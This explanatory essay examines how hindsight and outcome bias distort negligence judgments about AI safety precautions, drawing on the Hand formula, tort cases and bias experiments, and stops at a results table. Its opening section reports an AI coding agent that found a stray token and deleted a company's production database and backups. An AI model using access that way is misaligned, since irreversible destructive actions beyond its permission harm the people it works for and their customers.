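# Hindsight bias in judging which AI safety precautions were cheap and obvious

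## What is claimed when a safety precaution is called cheap and obvious?

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know how something turned out to overestimate how likely or foreseeable that result was beforehand. It is a standing problem for courts, which judge carelessness only after harm has occurred, and it now affects arguments about artificial intelligence. After an AI system causes harm, a critic or a plaintiff's lawyer names a safeguard that would have prevented it, and the developer's failure to install that safeguard looks inexcusable. Lawyers call such a safeguard an untaken precaution, meaning a specific measure that the defendant could have taken and is now blamed for not taking. The omission is sometimes inexcusable, but sometimes the safeguard looks cheap and obvious only because everyone now knows which of many possible accidents took place.

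In a typical case from April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the entire production database of PocketOS, a company that sells software to car rental businesses, along with the backups, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026). The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, explained in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the cloud host, Railway, kept the backups in the same storage volume as the data, and that the newest copy he could restore was three months old. According to Railway's own account, by Abdelwahab, the agent found a long-lived access token on disk and sent a delete command to Railway's API, the interface programs use to give the service instructions. The API carried out deletions immediately, with no undo, while people who deleted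 a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to reverse it.

Railway recovered the data and has since given API deletions the same 48 hours. The undo already existed in one part of the product, so its absence from the other part looks like plain neglect. That may be the right verdict, but it rests on four claims, any of which could be false while the others are true:

- The burden of the precaution was small.
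- The danger was foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable person could have anticipated this kind of harm before it happened.
- This measure stood out at the time among all the others that someone might have taken.
- The measure would have worked.

The evidence on PocketOS is stronger for some of the four than for others. On burden, Abdelwahab points out that automated build and deployment scripts relied on the API to delete immediately, so a delay imposed some burden, though evidently one that Railway could bear. The evidence for foreseeability looks stronger. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer reported losing a volume on 13 April, twelve days before Crane went public, and a Railway employee replied that API deletions were permanent and had no grace period. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, also told Crane that the deletion "1000% shouldn't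 be possible" and that the company had tests for this, which suggests people there had already thought about the danger.

It is harder to say whether the 48-hour delay stood out, because other people named other safeguards. Bekele's *The 9-Second Database Wipe That Proves Your AI Architecture Is a House* lists an audit of the token's permissions, backups kept apart from production data, a confirmation step for destructive commands, and a rehearsal of what happens when an agent guesses wrong. But an agent that can send a delete command can perhaps send the confirmation too, and a rehearsal might have tested some other mistake. Separate backups or a 48-hour delay would have saved the data, although the service would still have gone down until someone restored it. The charge of carelessness is therefore fairly strong for the missing delay and much weaker for the missing rehearsal, even though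 both sound equally simple in a list written afterwards.

### Negligence and the Hand formula

Negligence is legal fault for causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. A plaintiff in an American negligence case must prove four elements: the defendant owed a duty of care, the defendant breached it, the plaintiff suffered damage, and the breach caused that damage (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995, *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*). Duty is often easy to prove. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) notes that everyone, including AI developers, has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or their property. Breach is the failure to take that care, and most of the argument about burden, foreseeability and alternatives is about breach. Whether the precaution would have worked is a question of causation. Under the usual test, conduct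 is a factual cause of harm if the harm would not have occurred without it (Reynolds and Scales, 2010, *New Duty and Causation Analysis*).

The best-known account of breach comes from a case about a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, lay at a Manhattan pier with five other barges moored outside her. A tug called the *Carroll* came to move a barge from the next pier. Two men from the tug adjusted the *Anna C*'s lines until they were satisfied with them, then cast off a rope that was in the way. Minutes later all six barges broke adrift. Wind and tide carried the *Anna C* against a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole near her bottom. Nearby tugs with pumps could have kept her afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak. Her attendant, the bargee, had gone ashore twenty-one hours earlier. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner should bear part of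 the loss because the bargee was away.

Judge Learned Hand gave a test for when omitting a precaution is careless in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a decision of the federal appeals court for New York. He wrote that a barge owner's duty depended on three variables: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Under this test, known as the Hand formula, omitting a precaution is careless if B is less than P multiplied by L.

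Invented numbers show how Hand's formula works, since he gave none. Suppose a daytime attendant costs $10 a day and a sinking costs $20,000. The expected loss equals the attendant's cost when an unattended barge has a 1 in 2,000 chance of breaking loose and sinking on a given day. In a crowded harbour where the chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $20 a day, so leaving the barge unattended is careless. At a quiet pier where the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $2 a day, so leaving it unattended is reasonable.

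Only the loss that the precaution can prevent counts on the right-hand side. If an attendant would save the barge in half of such accidents, the preventable loss in the crowded harbour falls from $20 to $10 a day, and leaving the barge unattended is no longer careless. Hand found that a bargee aboard would not have stopped the barges breaking loose, because the men from the tug would have ignored any protest about the lines. But the bargee would have found the leak and called for help. The owner could therefore recover the collision damage in full, but had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking.

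Burden is also more than money. Hand remarked that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", because a man who lives aboard still has to go ashore at times. Burden covers all of a precaution's drawbacks, including lost usefulness, new risks and false positives. A false positive occurs when a safeguard acts although there was no danger, as when a confirmation step halts a script that was deleting data its owner wanted gone.

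Perry (2023) argues in *Harmful Precautions* that courts have nearly always counted only what a precaution costs the defendant. He gives the example of a bus that takes medical staff to a hospital. Driving at thirty miles an hour instead of fifty spares pedestrians $500 of expected harm, but it costs the driver $50 and deprives patients of care worth $480. The total cost is $530, so the precaution does more harm than good. If a court counted only the driver's $50, failing to slow down would seem careless. Perry found one judge, Richard Posner, who had acknowledged the problem in passing. Posner wrote in a 1999 case that if a precaution against one type of accident makes another type more likely, that effect is a cost of the precaution. An AI safeguard that blocks useful work has costs of the same kind, and most of them fall on users.

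### What the defendant could have known

The formula gives a fair answer only with the right values, and the law is clear about which values those are. Kamin and Rachlinski explain that a judge or jury must assess a precaution's costs and benefits based on what the defendant knew or should have known at the time. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, refers to the "foreseeable likelihood" and "foreseeable severity" of harm in its definition of negligence. Zipursky (2009), in *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause*, reads the word "foreseeable" as a deliberate choice. Hindsight may show how much precaution the real danger justified, but negligence depends on how the matter would have looked to a reasonable person.

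This rule does not excuse a defendant who never thought about the danger. According to Zipursky, the Institute's comments cover both inadvertent and deliberate carelessness, and reasonable care sometimes includes taking steps to find out how likely an injury is. A developer therefore cannot defend itself by saying it did not foresee the harm if a reasonable developer would have foreseen it or run a test that would have revealed it.

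Hand relied only on what the owner could have known the day before. It was wartime, the January days were short, and tugs were constantly moving barges in and out of the piers. Under those conditions, he wrote, it was reasonable to expect that somebody might handle the lines carelessly. He limited the ruling to daylight working hours and left open whether a barge needed anyone aboard at night, a question that harbour custom might settle.

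It is hard to reason this way after a sinking. The $20,000 loss is now a fact, the attendant would have cost $10, and hiring one seems clearly right. But whether the owner was careless still depends on whether the chance of a sinking, judged the day before, was above or below 1 in 2,000. An observer who would have put it at 1 in 5,000 before the sinking, and puts it at 1 in 1,000 afterward, now judges the owner careless instead of reasonable, without any new evidence about what the owner knew.

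### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

That shift in the estimate is hindsight bias. Fischhoff first demonstrated it in 1975, in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. People who knew how an episode ended gave that ending a higher probability, and were largely unaware that the knowledge had affected them. Outcome bias is a separate tendency to rate the same decision as worse when it turns out badly, even if the judge's estimate of the odds has not changed.

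Hindsight bias distorts beliefs about what people could have foreseen, while outcome bias distorts the evaluation of what they did (Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch, 2015, *Looking back on the London Olympics*). Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, described a 55-year-old man with a heart condition whose doctor decides on a bypass operation. The bypass would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but it kills 8% of the people who have it. Suppose the man dies. Someone who now feels that the doctor should have seen the death coming, and that the risk must have looked more like 30%, shows hindsight bias. Someone who accepts that the risk was 8% but still thinks less of the decision because the man died shows outcome bias.

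In the Hand formula, hindsight bias inflates P, the probability of harm. Outcome bias can change the verdict even when P, L and B stay the same, so agreeing on the probabilities does not remove it. Using the outcome is not always an error, however. Baron and Hershey point out that when outsiders cannot tell what a decision maker knew, a bad result is some evidence that the decision was bad.

### Why AI safeguards are exposed to both

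When Hand considered the absent bargee, he reviewed more than a dozen harbour decisions, the oldest from 1843, and still concluded that no general rule emerged. AI developers have much less precedent to consult. In May 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues found little if any case law on the liability of companies that build general-purpose models, and could not say how courts would decide which injuries were unforeseeable. They expected courts to treat public warnings from experts, and the companies' own statements about misuse, as evidence that a harm was foreseeable. That seems right for broad categories of harm, but a broad warning gives little help in estimating P, the probability of a particular harm. A company may know that agents sometimes do destructive things and still have no sound figure for how often one will come across a stray token and delete a customer's data. The vaguer the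 estimate was beforehand, the more easily people who know the outcome can overstate it.

Industry custom, meaning what others in the same industry ordinarily do, would normally make this judgement more consistent. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, but in 2024 the best practices for advanced AI were still emerging. The law is also unsettled. In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House wanted to keep AI safe through lawsuits rather than new rules, while experts warned that American law might not cover agents that go rogue. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questions whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents pose to third parties. If lawsuits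 replace rules, judges and juries will work out much of the standard of care after the harm, in cases such as those against OpenAI over ChatGPT.

AI developers will also have many safeguards to choose from. Even a barge accident offers more than one. Anderson asks in *The Missing Theory of Variable Selection* why the *Carroll Towing* court considered only the cost of a watchman, and not a hull that stays watertight after a collision or a way for the other vessel to avoid the drifting barge. With an AI agent, the possible measures are spread over several companies: the one that trained the model, the one that built the tool around it, the host and the customer. Having many options doesn't excuse a developer for skipping a measure that passes the Hand test by itself. But after an accident, critics usually pick the one measure that fits what happened and consider only its cost, while the developer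 had to choose among all of them without knowing which accident would happen.

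## How does negligence law pick the precaution that should have been taken?

In a lawsuit, the plaintiff picks the precaution. Courts take the precautions the plaintiff alleges and ask whether a particular one, given what the defendant had already done, promised to save more in accidents than it cost. They do not usually work out the ideal level of care and then measure how far the defendant fell short of it. This account comes from law professor Mark Grady's 1989 article "Untaken Precautions", and Fennell (2018) quotes its central passage in *Accidents and Aggregates*. Under the usual statement of the rule, cited by Guttel (2007) in *The (Hidden) Risk of Opportunistic Precautions*, the plaintiff must prove that the measure would have prevented the injury and that it was reasonable to require it, for example because it passes the Hand formula.

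*The American Negligence Rule* (Grady, 2019) retells an English case from 1866, in which a passenger slipped on the exit stairs at King's Cross, on London's first underground railway. His lawyer named three measures that the railway could have taken. It could have replaced the brass edging on the steps, which 43,000 passengers a month had worn smooth, fitted handrails, or used lead edging, which would have stayed rough. The jury awarded the passenger £105, but the appeal judges reversed the verdict. They said handrails would have done little good because crowds often kept people from reaching the walls. Brass was the usual material for such stairs, and the man had climbed these ones every working day for almost eighteen months.

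This procedure saves the court a great deal of work, because the court has to examine only the measures the plaintiff lists. It also gives the defendant some protection. In *Cooley v. Public Service Co.* (1940), a power line broke in a storm and fell on a telephone wire, and the noise injured a woman on the phone. She argued that the power company should have insulated its lines or hung wire baskets under them. The New Hampshire court found that either measure would have kept fallen lines live and put people in the street at risk of electrocution. A better precaution might have existed, but she had to name it and prove that it was worth taking. The court counted a harm to third parties as part of the burden of the precaution, which Perry says courts rarely do.

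### Why the choice comes after the accident

The plaintiff must prove both breach and causation. *Causation and Foreseeability* (Grady, 2013) explains that a court judges breach from the time when the defendant was planning its precautions, and causation from after the accident. Nobody can say which measure would have prevented an accident until it has happened, so the plaintiff's lawyer has to work backwards from it. The case therefore leaves out measures against accidents that did not happen, however good those measures were.

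Among the measures that remain, the lawyer has good reason to name the cheapest. A lower burden makes the Hand test easier for the plaintiff to meet, and a jury will more readily blame someone for not spending a little than for not spending a lot. This is not dishonest, since the plaintiff has to name such a measure. But a competent lawyer would produce a cheap precaution that fits the accident perfectly in almost any case, whether or not the defendant was careless, so its cheapness and fit are poor evidence of carelessness by themselves. The court still has to judge the omission as Oliver Wendell Holmes recommended in a passage reprinted in Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty*, by "eliminating the event as it actually turns out".

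Scholars disagree about how often courts pick the precaution by comparing costs and benefits. Wright (2003), in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"*, argues that courts seldom mention the Hand test and that it almost never explains their decisions. He counts only eleven opinions in which Hand himself mentioned it. Grady agrees that judges do not give juries the formula in ordinary negligence cases. They instead tell jurors to ask what a reasonably prudent person would have done. In his view, judges compare costs and benefits themselves when they dismiss claims or overturn verdicts that demand too much precaution. If he is right, no one tells the jury to estimate how likely the harm was beforehand, and the main protection against an excessive verdict is a judge who makes that estimate later.

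### Ten possible failures and one general fix

Suppose a developer knows of ten ways in which its AI agent could fail during the coming year. Each failure has a 2% chance of occurring and would cause a $20 million loss. Each has its own fix, which costs $1 million and works perfectly. The expected loss from any one failure is 2% of $20 million, or $0.4 million, so each fix costs more than it would save on average. Under the Hand formula, the developer may reasonably leave out all ten fixes.

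If the failures are independent, there is still about an 18% chance that at least one of them will happen. Suppose the seventh does. The injured customer's lawyer points to the seventh fix, and the developer now seems to have had a choice between spending $1 million and causing $20 million in harm. Nobody mentions the other nine fixes, which would have cost $9 million and prevented nothing that year. But the accident doesn't change the choice the developer faced beforehand, which was between spending $1 million and accepting an expected loss of $0.4 million.

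Now add a general fix that costs $2 million and prevents all ten failures.

| Measure | Burden | Expected loss avoided | Passes the Hand test beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One specific fix | $1 million | $0.4 million | No |
| All ten specific fixes | $10 million | $4 million | No |
| One general fix | $2 million | $4 million | Yes |

Leaving out the general fix is careless, and the fix would have prevented the seventh failure, so the customer should win. The developer cannot argue that nobody could have known which failure would occur, because the general fix did not depend on knowing that. But a lawyer who looked only for the lowest price would name the $1 million fix and base a good case on the wrong precaution. The 48-hour delay that Railway lacked in the PocketOS case is closer to the general fix, since it allows recovery from a mistaken deletion whatever caused the mistake.

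The answer depends on the numbers. If the general fix stopped only half of the failures, it would cost $2 million and avoid $2 million of expected loss, so leaving it out would no longer be careless. A specific fix becomes worth its cost once the chance of the failure it prevents rises above 5%. A developer that had seen two near misses of the seventh kind might have had to put that chance at 6%, and a $1 million fix would then have avoided $1.2 million of expected loss. Warnings before the accident can therefore make a specific fix one that the developer should have made.

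Judge Benjamin Cardozo reasoned similarly in *Adams v. Bullock* (1919), which Grady describes. A twelve-year-old boy crossed a railway bridge in Dunkirk, New York, swinging an eight-foot wire. It touched a trolley company's live wire, which ran more than four and a half feet below the top of the parapet, and the shock burned him. A jury found the company negligent. Guarding the wire at that bridge might not have cost much, but Cardozo wrote that the same accident could have been expected anywhere along the route, and that nobody could have picked the spot "unless fortified by the gift of prophecy". The company would have had to guard the whole line, and New York's highest court set the verdict aside.

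Cardozo also considered whether there was a general fix. He wrote that a company running wires for electric lighting could insulate them, and so might be negligent even if the chance of harm was remote. Trolley wires, however, have to stay bare to power the trolleys. On this reasoning, the trolley company escaped liability both because the accident was a surprise and because the company had no cheap measure that covered the whole line.

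### How much conduct to examine at once

Whether a defendant is found negligent can depend heavily on how much of its conduct the court examines together, which Fennell calls a question of aggregation. In her main example, a ball leaves an unfenced cricket ground at a height of seven feet ten inches and kills a passer-by. An eight-foot fence would have cost $1,000 and prevented $1,200 of expected harm, so the club seems to have been careless. But the first six feet would have cost $800 and prevented $1,100 of that harm, while the last two would have cost $200 and prevented only $100. A careful club would therefore have built a six-foot fence, which the ball would have cleared.

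On a strict view of causation, the club should win, because the fence it ought to have built would not have saved the victim. Grady's account leads to the opposite result, and Fennell defends it. The plaintiff may present the eight-foot fence as a single measure, because the whole fence is worth its cost and would have stopped the ball. If the club had built a six-foot fence, the plaintiff could complain only about the missing two feet, and would lose. The club would also escape liability for a ball that left at sixty feet, because a fence that high is not worth building.

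The argument for this rule concerns a club that is unsure what a court will require. In another of Fennell's examples, each extra foot of fence costs $100. The sixth foot prevents $175 of harm and the seventh prevents $75, so six feet is again the right height. Under the strict view, a club that builds seven feet wastes $100, because six feet already protects it from liability. A club that builds only five saves $100 but faces $175 in expected liability, a net loss of $75. Building too little is therefore the cheaper mistake for the club, even though building too much is cheaper for society, because the seventh foot costs only $25 more than it saves. Letting plaintiffs treat the fence as one measure makes it more expensive for the club to build too little.

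An obvious objection is that the club has to pay for a death that reasonable care would not have prevented. Fennell accepts that this is a limited form of strict liability, meaning liability without fault. She would allow it only where the steps are so closely related that it would usually be hard to tell which of them mattered. A plaintiff could not, for example, combine the club's failure to maintain its car brakes with a demand for a thirty-foot fence.

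The same reasoning changes the ten-failure example if the general fix covers only nine of the failures. It then costs $2 million and avoids $3.6 million of expected loss. If the tenth failure happens, a developer that had installed the general fix would face a claim only about the tenth specific fix, and that claim should fail because the fix costs $1 million and avoids only $0.4 million. If the developer had installed nothing, the plaintiff could try to present both fixes as one $3 million programme that avoids $4 million, though a court might not accept that they belong together. Still, a developer that took the worthwhile general measure is in a much better position to argue that a demand for a specific fix is hindsight than one that took no measure.

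A partial measure does not always protect the defendant, however. In Fennell's adaptation of the *Carroll Towing* case, a barge owner pays $100 for a daytime attendant who prevents $120 of expected loss. Adding a night attendant would cost another $100 and prevent only $85 more, so the owner can refuse to add one. But a single attendant who lives aboard would cost $180 and prevent $205. Replacing the daytime attendant with a resident one would therefore cost $80 more and prevent $85 more, and a plaintiff could argue that the owner should have done so. Likewise, an AI developer with several narrow filters might show that no further filter was worth adding and still have to explain why it did not use a different design.

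### Precautions that people sometimes forget

Grady distinguishes durable precautions, such as a fence, which keep working once they are in place, from nondurable ones, which someone has to repeat, such as checking the fence for holes, looking in the mirror before changing lanes, or counting the sponges before closing up a patient. In a 1988 article, "Why Are People Negligent?", he argued that better durable technology usually gives people more repeated tasks to perform, and so more chances to forget one.

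When someone does forget a precaution, it seems as though taking it would have required very little effort. Suppose a surgeon leaves a sponge in one patient in a million, an example Fennell takes from a casebook by Ward Farnsworth and Grady. Counting the sponges again that time would have taken moments and prevented a serious injury, so the extra count easily passes the Hand test. But nobody can decide to be careful only on the one occasion that matters. The surgeon would have had to count correctly a million times in a row, and Grady points out that such consistency is a greater burden than the sum of the individual acts.

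A court would probably take a different approach to a machine that counted sponges with the same error rate. It would look at the machine's whole record and ask whether a more accurate one was worth the price, and it might well decide that it was not. Cooter and Porat (2014), in *Lapses of Attention in Medical Malpractice and Road Accidents*, argue that reasonable people lapse from time to time, and that making them liable for these lapses distorts how they take care and which activities they choose. They would let defendants show that a mistake was an unusual lapse in otherwise careful conduct.

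That defence calls for caution. *Mindlessness and Nondurable Precautions* draws on psychological research suggesting that most remembering is automatic once a routine is in place. If remembering takes almost no effort, courts lose little by ignoring that effort. In practice, a jury also sees only one mistake and cannot tell whether it was the surgeon's first or one of many. The surgeon's record would help, but courts rarely admit earlier errors as evidence of negligence. Grady thinks they fear that juries would make too much of a small and perhaps unlucky sample.

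Juries sometimes forgive the defendant's mistake. In *Minnegren v. Nozar* (2016), a driver ran a stop sign in front of two independent witnesses, hit another car, and told the court that he was "only human". A Los Angeles jury found for him, and the appeal court let the verdict stand. Grady found many such verdicts for surgeons, pharmacists and drivers, while other juries held defendants liable for similar slips. So defendants who failed to take a precaution that was easy and obvious in hindsight are not always held liable, but they have to rely on the jury's sympathy.

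Courts look more closely at whether the defendant had a sound plan than at single lapses in carrying it out. A surgeon who never counts sponges is in a worse position than one who always counts them and once gets the number wrong. In a 2012 Georgia case, a nightclub's staff and uniformed officers searched every customer in two stages but missed a weapon that one customer then used on another. The court ruled for the club. Grady reads the decision as refusing to punish a business for every lapse in an elaborate safety plan. The rule is sensible, but defendants cannot count on it. Grady also argues in *Unavoidable Accident* (2009) that using new safety technology can make a court more likely to attribute an accident to negligence.

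AI developers use precautions of both kinds. A filter that examines every request works like the sponge-counting machine, and its logs may show how often it fails. An employee who reads the filter's alerts is more like the surgeon. If that employee overlooks an alert and someone is hurt, reading one more message would have prevented the harm, but a fairer test is whether the developer had a reasonable system for reviewing all the alerts, including enough people to do it.

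### When a whole industry leaves the precaution out

A defendant often answers that nobody else in the business took the precaution either. Courts treat custom as evidence of reasonable care, as the appeal judges did with the brass stairs at King's Cross, but they do not have to follow it. The best-known statement of that rule is another opinion by Learned Hand, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs were towing barges of coal from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off the New Jersey coast. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, and Hand concluded that the masters would have taken shelter if they had heard the weather forecasts. He wrote that a suitable set was cheap and reasonably reliable, but that only one company supplied its tugs with them. The lack of a general custom did not excuse the other companies, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged"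 in adopting new devices. He added that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

Historians of the case have questioned whether the tug trade had lagged at all in adopting radios. A tug captain testified that 90% of coastal tugs carried radios, many of them owned by the masters, and the trial judge found that using them was almost a universal practice. Hand counted only the radios that tug owners supplied. Richard Epstein, a legal scholar who published a history of the case in 1992, argued that custom already favoured radios and that Hand had no need to override it. If so, the finding of carelessness was sound, and the evidence for it was what tug masters were doing before the storm, but the case gives little support to the idea that judges can recognise a cheap precaution that a whole trade has missed.

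In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington Supreme Court went further, citing *The T.J. Hooper* and holding two eye doctors negligent as a matter of law. Barbara Helling had seen them over about nine years, and they had attributed her irritation to contact lenses. When they finally measured her eye pressure, she was 32, had glaucoma, and had lost almost all of her peripheral vision. Experts for both sides testified that the profession did not require routine pressure tests for patients under 40, since glaucoma affects only about one in 25,000 of them. The jury found for the doctors. In reversing the verdict, the judges stressed that the test was simple, harmless and inexpensive.

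The price of the test was only part of its burden. Many people with raised eye pressure never develop glaucoma, and some people with glaucoma have normal pressure, so the test produces false positives and misses cases. Suppose, with invented figures, that doctors test 25,000 patients under 40 at $5 each, which costs $125,000. If the test wrongly flags 5% of them, about 1,250 healthy people need further examination, which at $100 each adds another $125,000. Finding the one real case then costs $250,000, or $500,000 on average if the test misses half the cases. A court might reasonably decide that a person's sight is worth that much, but it would have to make the comparison. The Washington court looked mainly at the low price of the test and at a woman who had gone nearly blind.

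Helling might have had a stronger claim if she had argued only that doctors should test patients under 40 who, like her, kept returning with eye complaints. That would have meant far fewer tests and false alarms, although whether her particular symptoms should have suggested glaucoma was a medical question. The custom is also in doubt, because a survey of ophthalmologists that Jerry Wiley published in 1981 suggested that many had been testing younger patients before the decision. Washington's legislature tried to restore the professional standard in 1975, but the state supreme court held in 1979 that the rule in *Helling* had survived.

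An AI developer therefore cannot defeat a negligence claim merely by showing that its competitors left out the same safeguard. But a court should not infer from the two cases that custom counts for little. Other companies' practices before the accident are among the few pieces of evidence that knowledge of the outcome cannot have influenced. If several companies considered a safeguard and rejected it, it may have had a burden that is easy to miss afterwards, such as blocking useful work. For similar reasons, some proposals would give compliance with industry standards more legal weight.

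An industry may also have omitted a precaution because nobody investigated it. Hemel (2016) points out in *Tort Law as a Public Good* that even a rational industry may fail to adopt a worthwhile precaution, because no single firm gains enough from finding out whether it is worth the cost. That could easily happen with AI, where testing a safeguard may be expensive and rivals can copy the result. Custom should count for more when the developer has records showing that it or others weighed the precaution, and for much less when it can show only that nobody used it.

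Custom is a less stable defence for AI developers than for doctors because there are so few leading developers. If one of them adopts a safeguard and its product remains useful, plaintiffs can cite that company against all the others, much as Hand cited the one company that supplied radios. The others might still have good reasons not to adopt the safeguard, such as having different users. If a jury accepts those reasons, its verdict will probably stand, unlike the verdict for the Washington doctors. Grady found that in ordinary negligence cases American courts very rarely declare a defendant careless as a matter of law. *The T.J. Hooper* was an admiralty case, which a judge decides without a jury.

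## How much does knowing the outcome change judgments of care?

A juror who overestimates a risk after an accident can still reach the right verdict. The developer with ten possible failures could reasonably leave out a $1 million fix if the chance of the failure was below 5%, and the real chance was 2%. A juror who puts the chance at 4% will still clear the developer, but one who puts it at 6% will find the developer careless. The verdict therefore depends on the size of the error, which psychologists have been measuring for about fifty years.

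### Estimates of what was likely

Fischhoff gave students at two Israeli universities short passages about unfamiliar events, such as the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and listed four possible outcomes for each. Some students read only the passage. The rest also read a sentence saying which outcome had occurred, but different groups were told different outcomes, so most of them were told something false. All the students then estimated how likely each of the four outcomes was, given the passage. Students who weren't told an outcome gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%.

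Fischhoff ran the experiment six times with four different events, which produced 24 comparisons. In every one, the students who had read an outcome thought it more likely than the students who had not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Reading the outcome roughly doubled the odds students gave it on average, and the increase ranged from 1.2 to 3.5 times.

Jurors who doubled the odds of a 2% failure would put its chance just under 4% and clear the developer, but if they multiplied the odds by 3.5, they would put it at almost 7% and wrongly find against the developer. These figures are a rough guide, because none of Fischhoff's outcomes had an average estimate below 6% beforehand. The odds also tended to rise most for the least likely outcomes, so the error for a very rare accident may be larger.

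Telling people to ignore the outcome helped very little. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing what happened, and the average increase was still 9.2 points. In a third, he asked 94 students to guess how other students who didn't know the outcome had answered, and the increase was 8.7 points. The third task is close to a juror's, since a juror must judge what somebody else could have expected.

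Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. One sentence in the passage on Nepal said that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who had read of a British victory rated its relevance 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who had read of a Gurkha victory rated it 4.11. Similarly, when lawyers read a developer's old messages after an accident, an engineer's warning about the failure that occurred could seem more important than it did at the time, among warnings about failures that never happened.

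Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have had mixed results. Psychologists often report differences between groups as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Chen and colleagues (2021) tested 890 people and found an average d of 0.60, according to *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications. But Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with a d of 0.12 when they combined all the comparisons. FORRT also lists a failed replication from 2024, but its result is worded so much like Seda's that both may come from the same data.

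A meta-analysis pools the results of many experiments, so it gives a better idea of the typical effect than any one of these experiments. Guilbault and colleagues (2004) combined 95 studies of hindsight bias and found an average d of about 0.39. The bias is therefore real but moderate on average, and the Brazilian result is a reason not to assume it appears in every group or with every kind of material.

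### Ratings of the decision itself

Outcome bias looks larger, at least in the best-known example. In their first experiment, Baron and Hershey asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The students knew the odds the doctor or patient had faced, such as an 8% death rate for a bypass operation. They saw most of the decisions twice, once with a good result and once with a bad one, and on average rated them 0.70 points higher when the result was good. They rated the doctor's decision to do the bypass 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died.

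The students gave both versions the same rating in almost half of the paired cases, and many said they had remembered their earlier answer. A juror sees only one version, so Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people online and showed each person a single result. They preregistered the study, publishing their plan before collecting the data. The average rating of the doctor's decision was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure (d = 1.10). When the patient had made the decision, the average ratings were 1.76 and 0.90 (d = 0.77).

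These effects are large, but they probably overstate what would happen in court. Aiyer and colleagues had no group that rated the decision without knowing the result, so some of the gap may come from people giving extra credit for success. In a negligence trial, only the drop caused by a bad result matters. A finding of negligence also requires more than a lower opinion of the doctor's decision. The average rating after a failed operation was still above zero, so people on balance did not call the decision incorrect.

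Participants in the replication also tended to say that they should take the outcome into account, with average answers above 4 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). This suggests that many jurors would disagree with a judge's legal instruction to ignore the outcome, not just have trouble following it. Only 44 people answered 1 or 2, and even they rated the decision higher after a success (d = 0.64), though the group was too small for a precise estimate. Using the outcome can be rational when it reveals something about what the decision maker knew, but here participants already had all the relevant information.

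### The bridge operator

Kamin and Rachlinski tested whether such effects could change a verdict. They based their experiment loosely on a real American case and played a half-hour recording, with slides, to 76 Stanford students. In the story, the city of Duluth had built a drawbridge over a river that usually froze from December to April. Boats didn't use the river in winter, so the bridge didn't need an operator to let them through. But ice or debris could jam under it and cause a flood, which an operator could prevent by raising the bridge. A winter operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1 million, so hiring one was worthwhile only if the annual chance of a preventable flood was above 10%. The students heard this threshold, which comes from the Hand formula, in the recording.

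One group of 25 students heard the evidence as a planning hearing and decided whether the city should hire an operator. Another 26 heard it as a trial and decided whether the city was liable for flood damage to a bakery. The city had not hired an operator, and in the first winter a barge broke loose, jammed under the bridge with the ice and caused the flood. The judge told these students to use only the information available when the city made its decision.

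The same six witnesses appeared in both versions, and their evidence left room for doubt. A meteorologist said the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, but never as high as the new bridge. A city engineer warned that ice or debris could create a dam. The dock inspector had not seen a boat break loose in winter in ten years. A retired inspector said it had happened four or five times in his 40 years, but couldn't recall the particular occasions.

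At the hearing, 6 of the 25 students (24%) would have hired the operator, while at the trial, 15 of the 26 (57.7%) found the city liable for negligence for not hiring one.

A third group of 25 students heard the trial with a warning about hindsight. The judge told them at the start to consider how events could have turned out differently. At the end he reminded them that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways the flood might not have happened. The city's lawyer also asked them to picture the waste of paying someone to sit in a booth all winter. Fourteen of them (56.0%) found the city liable, almost the same share as without the warning.

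The students' probability estimates are harder to interpret. The two trial groups are combined here:

| What students heard | Against the operator, or city not liable | For the operator, or city liable |
|---|---|---|
| Planning hearing | 19 students, average estimate 7.0% | 6 students, average estimate 15.9% |
| Trial after the flood | 22 students, average estimate 6.5% | 29 students, average estimate 17.8% |

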